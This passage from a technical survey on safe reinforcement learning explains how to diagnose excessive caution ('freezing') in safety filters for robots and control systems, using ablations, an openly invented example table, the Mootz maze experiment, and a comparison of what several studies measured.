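The measurements show how cautious a system is, but finding the cause requires changing one part at a time and testing every version from the same starting states. Hamilton and colleagues found studies that had given easier starts only to the safe methods. When they corrected this and similar inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of adaptive cruise control, used the same starts, random seeds and fallback for every version. It switched two new components on and off separately and traced the whole improvement in safety to one of them, an adjustable margin.

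The tester should run the system with the safeguard on and, in a simulator, with it off. The tester should also run the fallback alone and try both a looser and a tighter threshold. Finally, the tester should compare the system with an agent that has a crash penalty instead of a safeguard, is tuned for both success and safety, and has the same prior data as the system. Recovery RL's comparison falls short because the agent with a fixed penalty did not use the recorded violations that trained the safety critic.

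These results, also invented, are for 100 runs of each version:

| Version | Arrivals | Crashes | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on | 60 | 1 | 39 |
| Safeguard off | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| Fallback alone | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Looser threshold | 82 | 1 | 17 |
| Tighter threshold | 35 | 1 | 64 |
| Tuned penalty, no safeguard | 55 | 6 | 39 |

The original safeguard prevented more crashes than the penalty but left just as many time-outs, so it did not reduce freezing. The task policy never timed out on its own, so the safeguard caused the freezing. Loosening the threshold turned 22 time-outs into arrivals, so much of the excess caution came from the threshold. But one crash in 100 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of nearly 5%, so the tester would need many more runs before adopting the looser setting.

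Other patterns point to other parts of the system:

| Where the caution is | Pattern of results |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A looser threshold brings more successes and fewer unnecessary interventions, with almost no extra violations |
| Model | A looser threshold also lets in more violations, but a more accurate model reduces unnecessary interventions without doing so |
| Correction | Most interventions are necessary, but a milder or shorter correction would have been just as safe |
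| Fallback | Blocked actions fail on replay when the existing fallback takes over, but not when a better controller does |
| Training signal | Interventions are rare, but the agent is slow or idle even with the safeguard off, and improves when retrained without the penalty |

More than one pattern can appear at once. For example, a long wait and a cautious monitor both slowed Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot.

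In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), agents trained with a safeguard and an intervention penalty reached few goals after the researchers removed the safeguard. In one set-up, they still reached only 0–13% of goals with it switched back on, which rules out its removal as the cause and points to the training signal. In a preliminary test of three penalty weights, the largest had produced the fewest collisions. Choosing a weight by collisions alone can favour agents that achieve little.

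### A case where the model was to blame

The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues shows how a model can make a safeguard cautious. A planner steered the ball using camera images, which a neural network had compressed into a short list of numbers. The network had learned to predict what would happen next, and its list left out the block. A safeguard that relied on this list could not detect whether the block was in the way, so it had to reject many safe actions to avoid accepting dangerous ones.

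Mootz and colleagues measured this from recorded data by grouping similar summaries and actions. If a group contains 80 safe actions and one dangerous one, a safeguard that makes one decision per group must refuse all 81 to block the dangerous one. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall in such mixed groups, and they prove that it is the smallest share such a safeguard can refuse while blocking every recorded dangerous action. The overlap was 96–97% with the planner's summary and 44–46% with a separate network trained only to recognise danger. These figures depend on the size of the groups, and a safeguard that distinguishes actions within a group can do better.

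They then built such safeguards and set each threshold so that the safeguard would accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The planner and the fallback, which braked the ball, were the same throughout. The last three columns cover the 109 runs in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal:

| Information available to the safeguard | Safe actions refused in recorded data | Reached the goal | Stopped short | Hit something |
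|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Planner's summary | 30.2% | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Planner's summary, also trained on safety labels | 31.8% | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| Separate safety network | 19.4% | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| True positions | 25.9% | 74% | 22% | 4% |

Better information roughly doubled the share of runs that reached the goal. Loosening the threshold would have been a poor substitute. With the planner's summary, the researchers got the safeguard to refuse only 4.1% of safe actions by letting it accept 20% of dangerous ones, ten times the previous share.

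Even the best safeguards stopped the ball in 22% of these runs, although the goal was reachable. Compared with no safeguard, they mostly turned collisions into stops rather than arrivals. Knowing the true positions did not reduce these stops, so the remaining caution probably has another cause, such as a planner that keeps proposing the same blocked route. The experiment covers only one maze and one planner, and the threshold was set on random actions rather than the planner's proposals.

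### What the main studies measured

Few studies report enough to apply the whole procedure:

| Study | Measured | Missing from the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Successes and violations, both separately and as a ratio | Intervention rate, idle time, unnecessary interventions |
| Krasowski and colleagues | Reward, violations, intervention rate | Idle time, unnecessary interventions |
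| Hamilton and colleagues | Success, episode length, violations, interventions and size of corrections, with the safeguard on and off | Idle time, unnecessary interventions |
| Oh and colleagues | Return, violations during training | Intervention rate, idle time, time under fallback control |
| Markgraf and colleagues | Return and interventions for several penalty weights | Idle time, unnecessary interventions |
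| Daneshmand and colleagues | Reward, falls, share of steps under recovery, performance with recovery off | Unnecessary interventions |
| Mootz and colleagues | Safe actions refused, goals reached, stopped runs, collisions, runs in which the fallback acted | Completion time, share of time under fallback control |

Only Mootz and colleagues directly measured how many safe actions the safeguard refused. Daneshmand and colleagues say their recovery policy takes over far more often than the robot would have fallen, because they set the safe region conservatively. Their low number of falls is therefore weak evidence of how many interventions the robot needed.

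When these measures are missing, a high return can still show that an agent did not freeze if the task rewards progress, as Oh and colleagues' Goal task does. Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark rewards holding still, so a high return there cannot rule out freezing.
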